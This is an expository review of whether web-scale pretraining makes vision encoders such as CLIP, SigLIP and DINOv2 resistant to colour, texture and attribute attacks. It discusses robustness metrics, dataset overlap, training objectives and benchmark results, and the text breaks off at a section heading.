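# Whether large-scale pretraining makes vision models resistant to colour, texture and attribute attacks

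## The models, the attacks and the measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. In most research that list comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Classifiers trained on ImageNet do well on new photographs of the same kind, but altering a picture can change the predicted label even when the object is still obvious to a person. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example. The best-known kind changes each pixel by an amount too small to notice. A semantic attack makes a visible change, such as a new colour or surface, and counts as an attack because a person would still give the picture the same label.

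The strongest vision models are now trained on images from the web rather than on ImageNet. Web-scale pretraining means training on hundreds of millions of images or more, gathered largely from the web, before any adaptation to a particular task. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, credited such models with unprecedented robustness to natural distribution shift, meaning differences between training and test images that nobody designed to cause errors, such as sketches in place of photographs. Whether this advantage holds when an attacker designs the differences is a separate question, and published answers are hard to compare, partly because authors mean different things by an attack.

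### Learning from captions, learning from images alone

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a text encoder does the same for a piece of text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million image-text pairs from public internet sources by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries, with up to 20,000 pairs per query. Training works on a batch of $N$ pairs at a time, 32,768 in CLIP's case. It computes the similarity of every image with every text in the batch and adjusts both encoders so that the $N$ true pairings score high and the $N^2-N$ false ones score low. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $y_j$ for that of text $j$, both scaled to length one, and $t$ for a learned scale factor.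 The loss for image $i$ is then

$$-\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}$$

and a mirror-image term does the same for each text. In effect, every image sits a multiple-choice test with 32,768 captions as the options.

SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, replaces the multiple-choice test with yes-or-no questions. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, scored each image-text combination on its own, with the loss

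$$\log\left(1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}\right)$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatch. The learned offset $b$ starts at −10, since nearly all combinations in a batch are mismatches and training goes more smoothly if the model expects one from the outset. The new loss saves memory and does better at small batch sizes. It probably changes little about what the encoder learns: when Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, swapped one loss for the other in a small controlled experiment, the average score on a set of visual question-answering tasks went from 41.4 to 40.8.

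*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) does without captions, partly because a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. Its model, from Meta, learns from images without object labels, using two networks, a student and a teacher. Each receives a different crop of the same image and turns it into a probability distribution over a set of learned prototypes. Training adjusts the student to bring its distribution $p_s$ closer to the teacher's $p_t$, by minimising $-\sum p_t \log p_s$. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's past weights. A second task hides some patches of the image from the student, which must reproduce the teacher's output for those patches.

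The training sets differ in size by a factor of thousands.

| Training set | Images | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | ResNet-50 and other ImageNet-trained models |
| ImageNet-21K (or 22K) | about 14 million | larger supervised classifiers, usually with ImageNet-1K added |
| LVD-142M | 142 million | DINOv2 |
| OpenAI's web pairs | 400 million | the original CLIP |
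| DataComp-1B, LAION-2B, DFN-5B | 1.4 to 5 billion | later open CLIP models |
| LVD-1689M | 1.689 billion | DINOv3 |
| WebLI | 10 billion, or 22 billion by another count | SigLIP, SigLIP 2 |

Most replications of CLIP rely on open collections such as LAION because OpenAI never released its 400 million image-text pairs, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Sources differ on the size of WebLI. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which compared 36 vision models, lists it at 22 billion images. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts (the short descriptions that web pages attach to pictures), so the 22 billion figure looks like the sum of the two. In any case, the first SigLIP models used only the English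 pairs.

Most of DINOv2's 142 million training images come from ImageNet or were chosen for their similarity to it. Oquab and colleagues started with 1.2 billion web images and selected those that most resembled images in a list of curated datasets, including ImageNet. They kept all 14.2 million images of ImageNet-22K and added the four most similar web images for each, then the 32 most similar for each ImageNet-1K training image. Together these make up about 112 million images, or 79% of the training set. Most robustness tests alter ImageNet photographs, so they test DINOv2 on images similar to those it was trained on. CLIP's data has a weaker tie to ImageNet, because its query list included every entry of WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its classes.

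In this comparison, the selection of images affected accuracy more than their number did. Oquab and colleagues trained the same architecture for the same number of steps on three datasets and tested it on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. Accuracy was 59.4% with 142 million images drawn at random from their web source, 73.9% with the curated set, and 73.5% with ImageNet-22K alone, which is a tenth of the size.

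Three newer encoders are in use in 2026. SigLIP 2 keeps the sigmoid loss but adds a captioning task and, for the last fifth of training, student-teacher and hidden-patch objectives like those of DINOv2, so it combines methods from both families. Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025) relies on image-caption matching alone and reports that its most useful embeddings are in the middle layers of the network. *DINOv3* (Siméoni and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, scales up both the data and the model of the image-only DINO line. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of models on ultrasound images, includes DINOv3 as a strong general-purpose baseline and traces its training images to public Instagram posts. Much of the direct evidence on colour and texture attacks dates from 2023 and 2024, before any of these three encoders existed.

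### From encoder to classifier

CLIP can label images without further training, a procedure called zero-shot classification. The user writes each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names into a sentence such as "a photo of a red fox", and the text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding. The image takes the label of the text embedding closest to its own. The text embeddings replace the final layer of an ordinary classifier, but they come from words rather than labelled photographs. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet by using the sentence template instead of the class name alone, and they noted that "crane" by itself could mean the bird or the machine, both of which are ImageNet classes. SigLIP models classify in much the same way. *BiCLIP* (2026) describes the usual practice, which turns the similarities for all the classes into probabilities that sum to one, although SigLIP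 is trained only on yes-or-no questions.

DINOv2 has no text encoder, so it needs labelled examples to classify images. Training a linear head, a single layer on top of the frozen encoder, takes less compute than full fine-tuning, which continues training every weight in the network. The largest DINOv2 model reaches 86.5% on ImageNet with a linear head and 88.5% after fine-tuning.

CLIP encoders can also be used with either prompts or a linear head, and the choice affects accuracy considerably. OpenAI's best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet with prompts. Oquab and colleagues measured 85.3% with a linear head on the same encoder, a difference of nine points on unattacked images.

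### One fox, changed three ways

A photograph of a red fox in a meadow can illustrate the three kinds of change. A colour change might rotate the hue, which moves every pixel by the same angle around the colour wheel. A third of a turn makes the orange coat green and the green grass blue. A texture change might replace the fur with snakeskin but keep the outline and pose. This hurts models with a low shape bias, which rely more on surface than on outline. An attribute change alters some other property that can be described in words, such as the background, so the same fox could appear in a car park.

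All of this assumes that a person would still answer "red fox", which may not be true. ImageNet has separate classes for the grey fox and the Arctic fox. A bright green fox is still recognisably a red fox, but if the colour is drained from the picture, the label becomes debatable, and a model that answers "grey fox" has arguably made no mistake. Human checks are therefore part of the evidence, but they are often narrow. Zimmerli and colleagues had six people classify images under a geometric overlay, and accuracy stayed above 93%. However, the test used only ten visually distinct classes and did not cover the hue and saturation changes in the same study.

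How somebody arrives at the change matters as much as what the change is.

To make a random change, someone draws an angle at random and rotates the fox's hue by it, without using a model. Zimmerli and colleagues did this with angles from anywhere on the colour wheel, and in a separate test multiplied saturation by a random factor between 0.1 (nearly grey) and 1.9. They call these black-box attacks. That term normally means that the attacker cannot look inside the model, but here the attacker does not query it either.

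A selected edit is one that was kept because a model misclassified it. For example, a team might make 50 versions of the fox with different backgrounds, run them all through one model, and publish only those it gets wrong. Other models are then tested on the same fixed set. ImageNet-A does the same with unedited photographs, keeping those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The selecting model does badly on such a set by construction, and models that resemble it will tend to do badly too, so a low score partly reflects that resemblance.

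An optimised attack searches for a setting that makes the tested model fail. For the fox, it tries one angle after another until the model picks another label, usually following the model's gradients, which indicate the direction in which the score for "red fox" falls fastest. The most common version works on raw pixels. An L-infinity attack may change each colour channel of each pixel by at most a small fixed amount, such as 4 steps out of 255. Semantic versions search over hues, textures or other properties instead.

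A model can do well against random colour changes and still fail completely against an optimised one. If a model misreads the fox at 18 of the 360 whole-degree rotations, a random draw fools it 5% of the time, but a thorough search fools it every time because a single bad angle is enough. If the attacker can also vary saturation and texture, the bad settings may become such a tiny fraction of all the possible ones that a random draw will almost never hit them, though a search still can.

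### Counting failures

Two measures dominate the literature. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of originally correct predictions that become wrong after the change:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{images right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{images right before the change}}$$

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly under attack. UA2, the main score of the ImageNet-UA benchmark, averages robust accuracy over eight attacks.

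The two measures can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. Here are two invented models, tested on 1,000 images:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 900 | 700 |
| Of these, wrong after it | 270 | 140 |
| Attack success rate | 30% | 20% |
| Still right | 630 | 560 |
| Robust accuracy | 63% | 56% |

Despite its lower ASR, Model B classifies fewer images correctly under attack than Model A, because it classified fewer correctly to begin with. To match Model A's robust accuracy, it would need an ASR of 10%. The 700 images that Model B classified correctly before the attack are also probably the easier ones, so its ASR is measured on an easier test. Zero-shot CLIP models often have lower clean accuracy than fine-tuned models of similar size, so a comparison that reports only ASR may overstate their robustness. Studies of natural shift account for differences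 in clean accuracy by measuring effective robustness, which is accuracy on the shifted data beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

The table assumes that an attack never turns a wrong prediction into a right one, but sometimes it does. This matters where no unaltered original exists, as with the paintings and embroideries in the ImageNet-R test set. For that set, Zimmerli and colleagues estimated ASR from the drop in accuracy relative to ordinary photographs of the same classes. They checked this method on 19 attacks for which they had both versions of every image. The estimates were about 3 points too low on average, because newly correct predictions offset some of the newly wrong ones.

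### What else differs between two models

If a zero-shot CLIP model withstands hue rotation better than an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the cause could be its web-scale data, size, architecture, training objective or classification head. The larger of OpenAI's CLIP models in the Zimmerli comparison was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, against 1.2 million images for ResNet-50, and has 428 million parameters against 26 million. It is a transformer, while ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. It learned to match images with captions instead of predicting one of 1,000 labels, and its classification head is built from sentences.

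Pretraining datasets differ in both how many images they contain and which ones. Fang and colleagues listed five possible causes of CLIP's robustness to natural shift: the size of the training set, its distribution, language during training, language at test time through prompts, and the contrastive loss. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) considered a similar list, plus architecture and fine-tuning. They compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 fine-tuned ones and 127 models without caption training, and looked for factors that make a group of models depart from the general trend. They call the 127 models "ImageNet models", but some were pretrained on far more than ImageNet-1K.

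Comparing more models does not solve the problem, because the factors are correlated. Across the 36 models of Zimmerli and colleagues, training set size and model size have a correlation of 0.59, so a trend in one is partly a trend in the other. Model size is also hard to compare. Zimmerli and colleagues list the base SigLIP 2 model at 375 million parameters and the base DINOv2 model at 87 million, but Tschannen and colleagues put the SigLIP 2 image encoder at 86 million. The remaining parameters are presumably in the text encoder, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 entries. An attack on the image passes only through the image encoder, so the attacked parts of the two models are about the same size.

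Controlled training is the obvious remedy. Liu and colleagues trained CLIP and the first version of DINO with the same architecture on the same 10 million images for 20 epochs, so that only the captions differed. With linear heads, CLIP reached 65.8% on ImageNet and DINO 66.4%, compared with 79.5% and 76.1% for the official releases. The design isolates the effect of captions very well, but 10 million images is fewer than ImageNet-21K has, and Liu and colleagues call the step to billions crucial. They cite concurrent work by David Fan and colleagues, *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), which scaled DINO and CLIP to 7 billion parameters and 8 billion training examples. Comparing existing models within one family gives partial control. The Zimmerli set includes two CLIP models from the MetaCLIP project that have the same size and data selection method, but one was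 trained on 400 million image-text pairs and the other on 2.5 billion.

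## Why scale might help with natural shift and not with an attacker

A training set of hundreds of millions of web images probably includes foxes in photographs, drawings, logos and badly lit snapshots. When a test set replaces photographs with sketches, much of it resembles the training data, so average accuracy stays high. An attacker needs only one altered version that the model gets wrong, and can search for it wherever the training images are sparse. On this reasoning, a broader training set could raise accuracy on every natural test set and still leave almost every image open to attack. Whether that is right depends on where CLIP's advantage comes from and how a model's mistakes are distributed across the changes an attacker can make.

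### Robustness as distance from a trend

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Accuracy on the standard test set predicted accuracy on shifted data very well. The fit was almost perfect across 78 standard models on ImageNetV2, a second test set built by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure. A raw score on shifted data therefore reflects a model's general accuracy as well as its robustness.

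Effective robustness takes the general skill out. Call a model's accuracy on the standard set $\text{acc}_1$ and its accuracy on the shifted set $\text{acc}_2$. A baseline function $\beta$, fitted to the standard models, gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a given standard accuracy. (The fit is a straight line once both accuracies are on a logit scale, which stretches the ends near 0% and 100%.) The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the surplus:

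$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

A model on the trend line has $\rho=0$. A method can raise $\rho$ just by lowering standard accuracy, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in $\text{acc}_2$ that the method causes.

Most methods meant to improve robustness left models on or near the line. Extra training data was the main exception, but it didn't help reliably. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several models trained on a billion Instagram images gained about 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million of Google's images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Taori and colleagues also cut ImageNet's own training set by factors of up to 32. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the same line, so on ImageNetV2 the number of images from a fixed source made no difference to effective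 robustness.

CLIP was the first large departure from the line. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, as Fang and colleagues note, and OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. The difference is greater for art and other renditions. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compares two models built on ResNet-50. The ImageNet-trained model scored 76.1% on ImageNet and 35.1% on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions. Zero-shot CLIP scored 59.9% and 60.5%, so it was 16 points less accurate than the ImageNet-trained model on ImageNet but 25 points more accurate on ImageNet-R. CLIP's own two scores do not show that it recognises renditions as well as photographs, because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

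### Which property of the data

Fang and colleagues tested their five possible causes by elimination. Taori's subsampling result had already ruled out training-set size. To test captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs, then trained a CLIP model on the image-text pairs and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. Both models fell on the same trend line, and neither came near OpenAI's CLIP. Giving the new CLIP model OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness. More than a hundred combinations of prompt templates and class names did no better. Where they raised $\rho$, mixing the classifier with random guesses would have raised it by the same amount. Several image-only models trained on ImageNet with contrastive or related losses also stayed close to the line.

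Changing the training images did move models off the usual trend between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted sets. Fang and colleagues took YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, and trained an encoder on the images alone. They then fine-tuned it on the 11% of pictures whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name. This model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Its effective robustness was close to CLIP's, though it used no language model.

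Fang and colleagues conclude that a more diverse training distribution explains CLIP's robustness. Their experiments show only that the choice of images matters and that captions, prompts and the loss matter little. YFCC differs from ImageNet in more than diversity, and a model that gets 38% on ImageNet is far less accurate than OpenAI's. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. The result does suggest that 400 million images help because they include kinds of picture that ImageNet lacks, and that another 400 million of the same kinds might add accuracy without adding effective robustness.

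### Near-copies and shared styles

If CLIP's training set contains the test images, or pictures very like them, its measured robustness is partly due to that overlap. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for such pictures in LAION-400M, measuring similarity as the cosine between two images' embeddings in a CLIP model. About 3.1% of the sketches in the ImageNet-Sketch test set had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches without a close counterpart and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

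They then retrained CLIP on a filtered version of LAION. For each test sketch, they found the closest match in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was closer still, so the remaining data was no more similar to the sketches than ImageNet is. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The ImageNet trend line predicts roughly 14% for a model with the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, so filtering reduced CLIP's advantage from about 36 points to about 31.

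Training on sketches of other things, however, also helps a model recognise sketches of dogs. The 2023 study's pruning left in sketches of cats, cars and most other things, as its designers acknowledged. In a 2024 follow-up from largely the same group, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues call this domain contamination. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, added 12,000 from common test sets, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of the images in a deduplicated LAION are renditions, or about 16 million, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. The 2023 study's most heavily pruned training set still contained at least 6.4% renditions, or 12 million images.

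In the 2024 study, the researchers then trained CLIP on 57 million LAION images that the classifier had marked as natural. This model did noticeably worse on renditions, and they conclude that web-scale training "creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains. If Taori's subsampling result carries over, the smaller training set alone should not push the model off its trend line. When the 2024 researchers mixed natural images and renditions in different proportions, effective robustness on each domain changed with the mixture, which also suggests that the content of the training data, rather than its size, explains the drop.

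The two results are consistent. CLIP does not need near-copies of the test image in its training data, but it does need examples of the style. It can apparently learn what dogs look like from photographs and what sketches look like from other sketches, and combine the two. This limits its resistance to attacks, because the ability extends to combinations of familiar parts and there is no reason to expect it to cover a style that nobody uploads.

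The annotators counted a picture as natural if it kept fine-grained texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. The 16 million renditions therefore give CLIP practice with objects whose texture is missing. Line drawings may be poor preparation for misleading texture, such as snakeskin on a fox.

### From average error to attack error

The second half of the argument is mathematical and applies to any model. Let $T(x,t)$ be image $x$ after a change with setting $t$. For a hue rotation, $t$ is the angle. Let $e(x,t)$ equal 1 if the model mislabels the changed image and 0 if it does not. A test with random changes estimates an expectation over images and settings:

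$$\text{average error}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\,[e(x,t)]$$

An attacker who can try every setting succeeds on an image if at least one of them fails:

$$\text{attack error}=P_x\big(\text{some } t \text{ has } e(x,t)=1\big)$$

Both can be written in terms of $p(x)$, the share of settings that make the model fail on image $x$. The average error is the mean of $p(x)$ over all images. An attacker who tries $k$ random settings per image succeeds on a share $\mathbb{E}_x[1-(1-p(x))^k]$ of images. As $k$ grows, this approaches the share of images for which $p(x)$ is above zero.

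Suppose a random hue change fools a model on 10.8% of images, a rate taken from tests on real models. For simplicity, suppose the model gets every unchanged image right. What this means for an attacker depends on how the failures are distributed over the images.

| Pattern of failures | Average error | Broken by 20 random tries | Broken by a full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image fails at 10.8% of hues | 10.8% | 89.8% | 100% |
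| Half the images fail at 21.6% of hues, the rest never | 10.8% | 49.6% | 50% |
| 10.8% of images fail at every hue, the rest never | 10.8% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Every image fails at 5.4% of hues | 5.4% | 67.0% | 100% |

The top row follows from $1-0.892^{20}\approx 0.898$. The first and third rows are the extremes for this average error rate, because $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens out as $p$ grows, so repeated tries break the most images when errors are spread evenly across them. A random test can distinguish these two rows only if it records results for each image over many draws. The last row is more awkward for claims about scale, because that model makes half as many errors on average as the one in the third row, yet 20 tries break six times as many of its images.

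Most natural test sets measure only a model's average accuracy. They show each object in one version, and only ImageNet-A's images were selected because a model failed on them. Two video test sets in Taori's collection instead score a model on the worst frame in a group of similar neighbouring frames. On the other sets, a model can have high effective robustness and still have any of the attack errors in the table.

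For pixel noise, some evidence suggests that the top row is more realistic than the third. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford and colleagues, 2019) estimated how often random noise causes an error on each test image in CIFAR, a collection of very small photographs. Even models trained on noisy images misclassified many noisy versions of most test images. Hue has far fewer possible settings than noise, so the same pattern may not hold for it.

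### CLIP under attack

Wang and colleagues' benchmark tests the same models on seven natural shifts, three synthetic shifts and eleven attacks. The models are six of OpenAI's CLIP encoders with the usual prompts, the same six with automatically learned prompts, and four standard classifiers with matching architectures. Ten of the attacks are L-infinity attacks, run on 1,000 ImageNet images and on CIFAR-10's test set. In the main results, they can change each colour channel by up to 8/255. Four of them use the tested model's gradients. Another four create the altered image using a different network, a ResNet-152, and then try it on the tested model. The last two use only the tested model's output probabilities, estimating a gradient from repeated queries. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two pairs of models.

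| Test | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/16, standard | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 76.1 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 35.1 | 60.5 | 50.9 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.2 | 35.5 | 38.1 | 48.5 |
| Stylized ImageNet (replaced textures) | 20.2 | 12.7 | 36.4 | 25.8 |
| ImageNet-C (15 corruptions, average) | 39.2 | 26.7 | 60.1 | 43.9 |
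| Iterative attack carried over from ResNet-152 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 80.2 | 64.6 |
| Attack by repeated queries | 57.9 | 30.5 | 75.5 | 42.8 |
| Iterative attack with the model's own gradients | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

CLIP leads on renditions and sketches but trails in every row below them. Wang and colleagues report that it is 11.8 points behind on average across all the synthetic shifts and attacks. CLIP's lower starting accuracy explains only part of this gap. Under the query attack, the standard ResNet-50 keeps about three quarters of its original accuracy and CLIP keeps about half. Stylized ImageNet is the row closest to a texture attack, although its styles are random and not optimised against the model. There the standard network keeps 27% of its accuracy and CLIP keeps 21%, so CLIP's exposure to millions of renditions did not give it an advantage on replaced textures.

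The eleventh attack needs no search. It writes the name of a randomly chosen wrong class in eight places on the picture. Accuracy falls to 22.6% for CLIP's ResNet-50, while the standard ResNet-50 still gets 68.7%. CLIP learned from captioned web images to respond to written words as well as objects, so web-scale pretraining created a weakness here that ImageNet training does not produce.

Other parts of the comparison are less solid. Wang and colleagues describe the standard models as trained on ImageNet-1K, but 84.2% accuracy is high enough to suggest that the vision transformers were also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which would make the ResNet pairs the fairer test. The attack images transferred from ResNet-152 also favour CLIP's ResNets, since an attack made on one ImageNet-trained ResNet should transfer best to another. On CIFAR-10 the main result partly reverses. Under one of the query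 attacks, the standard ResNet-50 keeps 1.1% accuracy and CLIP's keeps 17.7%, and for ResNet-101 the figures are 3.0% and 33.9%. The standard vision transformers still do better than CLIP's on CIFAR-10, but one of them reportedly keeps 91% accuracy against a gradient attack at 8/255 while another attack reduces it to zero, so the gradient attack probably failed.

Wang and colleagues suspect that overlap between training and test data explains CLIP's good results on natural shifts. They used a CLIP encoder to find test images that closely resembled images in YFCC100M, a Flickr collection that supplied part of OpenAI's unreleased training set. When they removed those test images and scored the models again, accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet. But images with close matches online may be easier to classify, in which case removing them would lower any model's score. Mayilvahanan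 and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining without the LAION images that resembled ImageNetV2 too closely. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 barely changed, from 59.7% to 59.8%, so overlap seems a poor explanation for that test set at least.

The firmest result is for attacks that use the model's own gradients, and newer work confirms it with an attack half as strong. In *Diversifying Counterattacks*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP with ten gradient steps and a perturbation limit of 4/255. Without any defence, its accuracy fell from 59.72% to 0.00% on ImageNet, and from 61.51% to 0.06% on average over 16 datasets, which range from pets and cars to satellite images. A second attack method reduced the average to 0.07%. Later versions of CLIP with defences do better, but lose some accuracy on unaltered images.

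Such results show that web-scale pretraining does not protect against this attack, but not that it makes models more vulnerable, because undefended ImageNet models also fall to near-zero accuracy. A more informative measure is the smallest change that makes a model misclassify an image. In Wang's tests with an iterative gradient attack, the median was about 1/255 for the standard ViT-B/16 and a quarter of that for CLIP's ViT-B/16. That probably exaggerates the difference, since the median covers all images, and the smallest change may count as zero for images that CLIP already gets wrong.

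### The case that average error still matters

Ford and colleagues connect adversarial examples to ordinary errors under noise. If this connection holds, lowering average error would also help against attackers. Suppose the border between right and wrong answers near some image is flat and lies at distance $d$ from it. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each channel crosses the border with probability $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Any training that makes noise errors rarer must then move the border further from the image, so an attacker needs a larger change to cross it.

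However, cutting the noise error from 1% to 0.1% moves the border out by only a third, and doubling its distance would require an error of less than two in a million. At an error of 1%, the border is $2.33\sigma$ from the original picture. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a typical noisy version lies about $388\sigma$ from the original, about 167 times as far away as the nearest mistake.

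Wang's figures allow a rough check of Ford's account. Among the six CLIP encoders, those with higher accuracy under Gaussian noise also do better against the query attack, with one pair out of order. This is consistent with Ford's account, though encoders with higher accuracy on clean images tend to do better at both. The relation does not hold between CLIP and standard models. CLIP's ViT-B/16 is more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise (39.5% against 29.3%) but less accurate under the query attack (42.8% against 57.9%). The two models differ in architecture as well as training, so this comparison is a counterexample to a general rule but is weak evidence about the cause.

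Natural robustness is an even weaker guide to robustness against attacks. Across the non-standard models in Taori's collection, effective robustness to pixel attacks was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.05). There is a connection on other natural shifts. Models trained on attacked images had 6.7 points of effective robustness on consecutive video frames, and one of them had 22.7 points on ImageNet-R. All of this evidence predates CLIP, and it concerns how attack training affects robustness to natural shift, not the reverse.

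Scale is most likely to help against colour attacks, because simple colour changes have so few settings. Dividing hue, saturation and brightness into 20 steps each gives 8,000 combinations, so 400 million images spread evenly across them would supply 50,000 examples of each. If a model saw every combination often enough to get it right, an attacker restricted to those settings could not find one that fooled it. Pixel noise, even with only two possible values per channel, has $2^{150{,}528}$ combinations, which no dataset can cover.

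Web images are not spread evenly across colours, and green foxes are presumably rare in any collection. The count also depends on what the attacker is allowed to change. If the attacker can set the hue of ten regions of the picture separately, 20 possible hues per region already give about ten trillion combinations. Attacks like those in the ImageNet-UA benchmark, which search over colour and texture settings, are therefore a harder test than a single hue rotation.

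The corruption results in Wang's benchmark give a small test of the coverage idea. If broad training data helps most with simple tonal changes, CLIP should compare better with a standard model of the same architecture under those changes than under noise, measured by the share of clean accuracy each keeps. Under reduced contrast, CLIP keeps the larger share in three of the four model pairs (55% against 51% with ResNet-50), while under Gaussian noise it does so in only one. But it also keeps the larger share in only one pair under brightness changes, which are as simple as contrast changes. CLIP's lower clean accuracy also slightly inflates the share it keeps. The support for coverage is therefore weak. It also comes from fixed corruptions drawn once per image at each strength, so it can't show whether the remaining errors are limited to a few images or could be found for nearly every image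 by trying other variations.

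## How training objectives shape reliance on colour and texture

How a model uses colour depends on its training objective as well as on how often it has seen each colour. In training, CLIP has to pick the right caption for each image from a batch of 32,768. If one caption mentions a red car and another a blue car, an encoder that ignores colour has to guess between them. Captions often name colours and materials, so CLIP can lower its loss by encoding them. Little in its training discourages this. OpenAI's *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports a random square crop as the only data augmentation (random alteration of the training images), so CLIP never had to match an artificially recoloured picture with its original caption.

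Image-only methods like DINO train a network to give nearly the same output for two altered views of the same picture. *Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual alterations, which include colour jitter (random shifts in hue, saturation, brightness and contrast) and random conversion to greyscale. Two crops of one photograph usually share a palette, so without jitter the network could match them by colour alone. These changes may make one view of a fox green and the other grey, so the network has to rely on outline and fur.

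Training a model to match the embeddings of two colour-jittered views of an image pushes it to discard colour information. As a simplified calculation, suppose that a share $q$ of an embedding's squared length depends only on colour, that the rest is identical in both views, and that jitter makes the two colour parts unrelated. The average cosine similarity between the views is then $1-q$. Training aims for a similarity of 1, which drives $q$ towards zero. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) measured this effect on STL10, a small image dataset, and found that embeddings contained less information about an image's colour histogram as the jitter got stronger.

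This suggests DINO-type models should resist colour attacks better than CLIP, because a change the encoder ignores cannot alter the label. But colour jitter only reduces the average mismatch over random colour changes, and an attacker may be able to exploit a small remaining dependence on colour.

### A test with coloured light

Zini and colleagues tested part of this hypothesis by training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet without labels and varying only the colour augmentation. They used SimSiam, a simpler relative of DINO. One version had the usual jitter and greyscale, and another had "Planckian jitter", which imitates a change of lighting. It picks a random colour temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin and scales the red, green and blue channels to match the light a black body emits at that temperature. The researchers then trained linear heads on pictures of vegetables, fruit and birds,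 and tested the models on copies recoloured to simulate warmer or cooler light, assuming the originals were lit by white light.

With Planckian jitter, accuracy was almost constant under light between 4,000 and 14,000 kelvin. With the usual colour jitter, it fell as the light moved away from white, even though that jitter changes colours much more. This is likely because rotating the hue leaves grey surfaces grey, whereas warm light turns them orange, so a network can learn to ignore hue rotation and still be affected by warm light. Colour jitter may therefore protect a model against the colour changes it was trained on but not against an attacker who tints the picture. The test used 1.3 million training images and a preset range of lights, so it is not direct evidence about web-scale models or optimised attacks.

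Training at web scale does not require colour jitter. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) trained DINOv2 with cropping as the only augmentation and still obtained state-of-the-art features when the training set was large enough. Testing that model and an ordinary DINOv2 on the same hue rotations and tints would isolate the effect of jitter, since the objective and data would be the same.

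### How much colour the encoders keep

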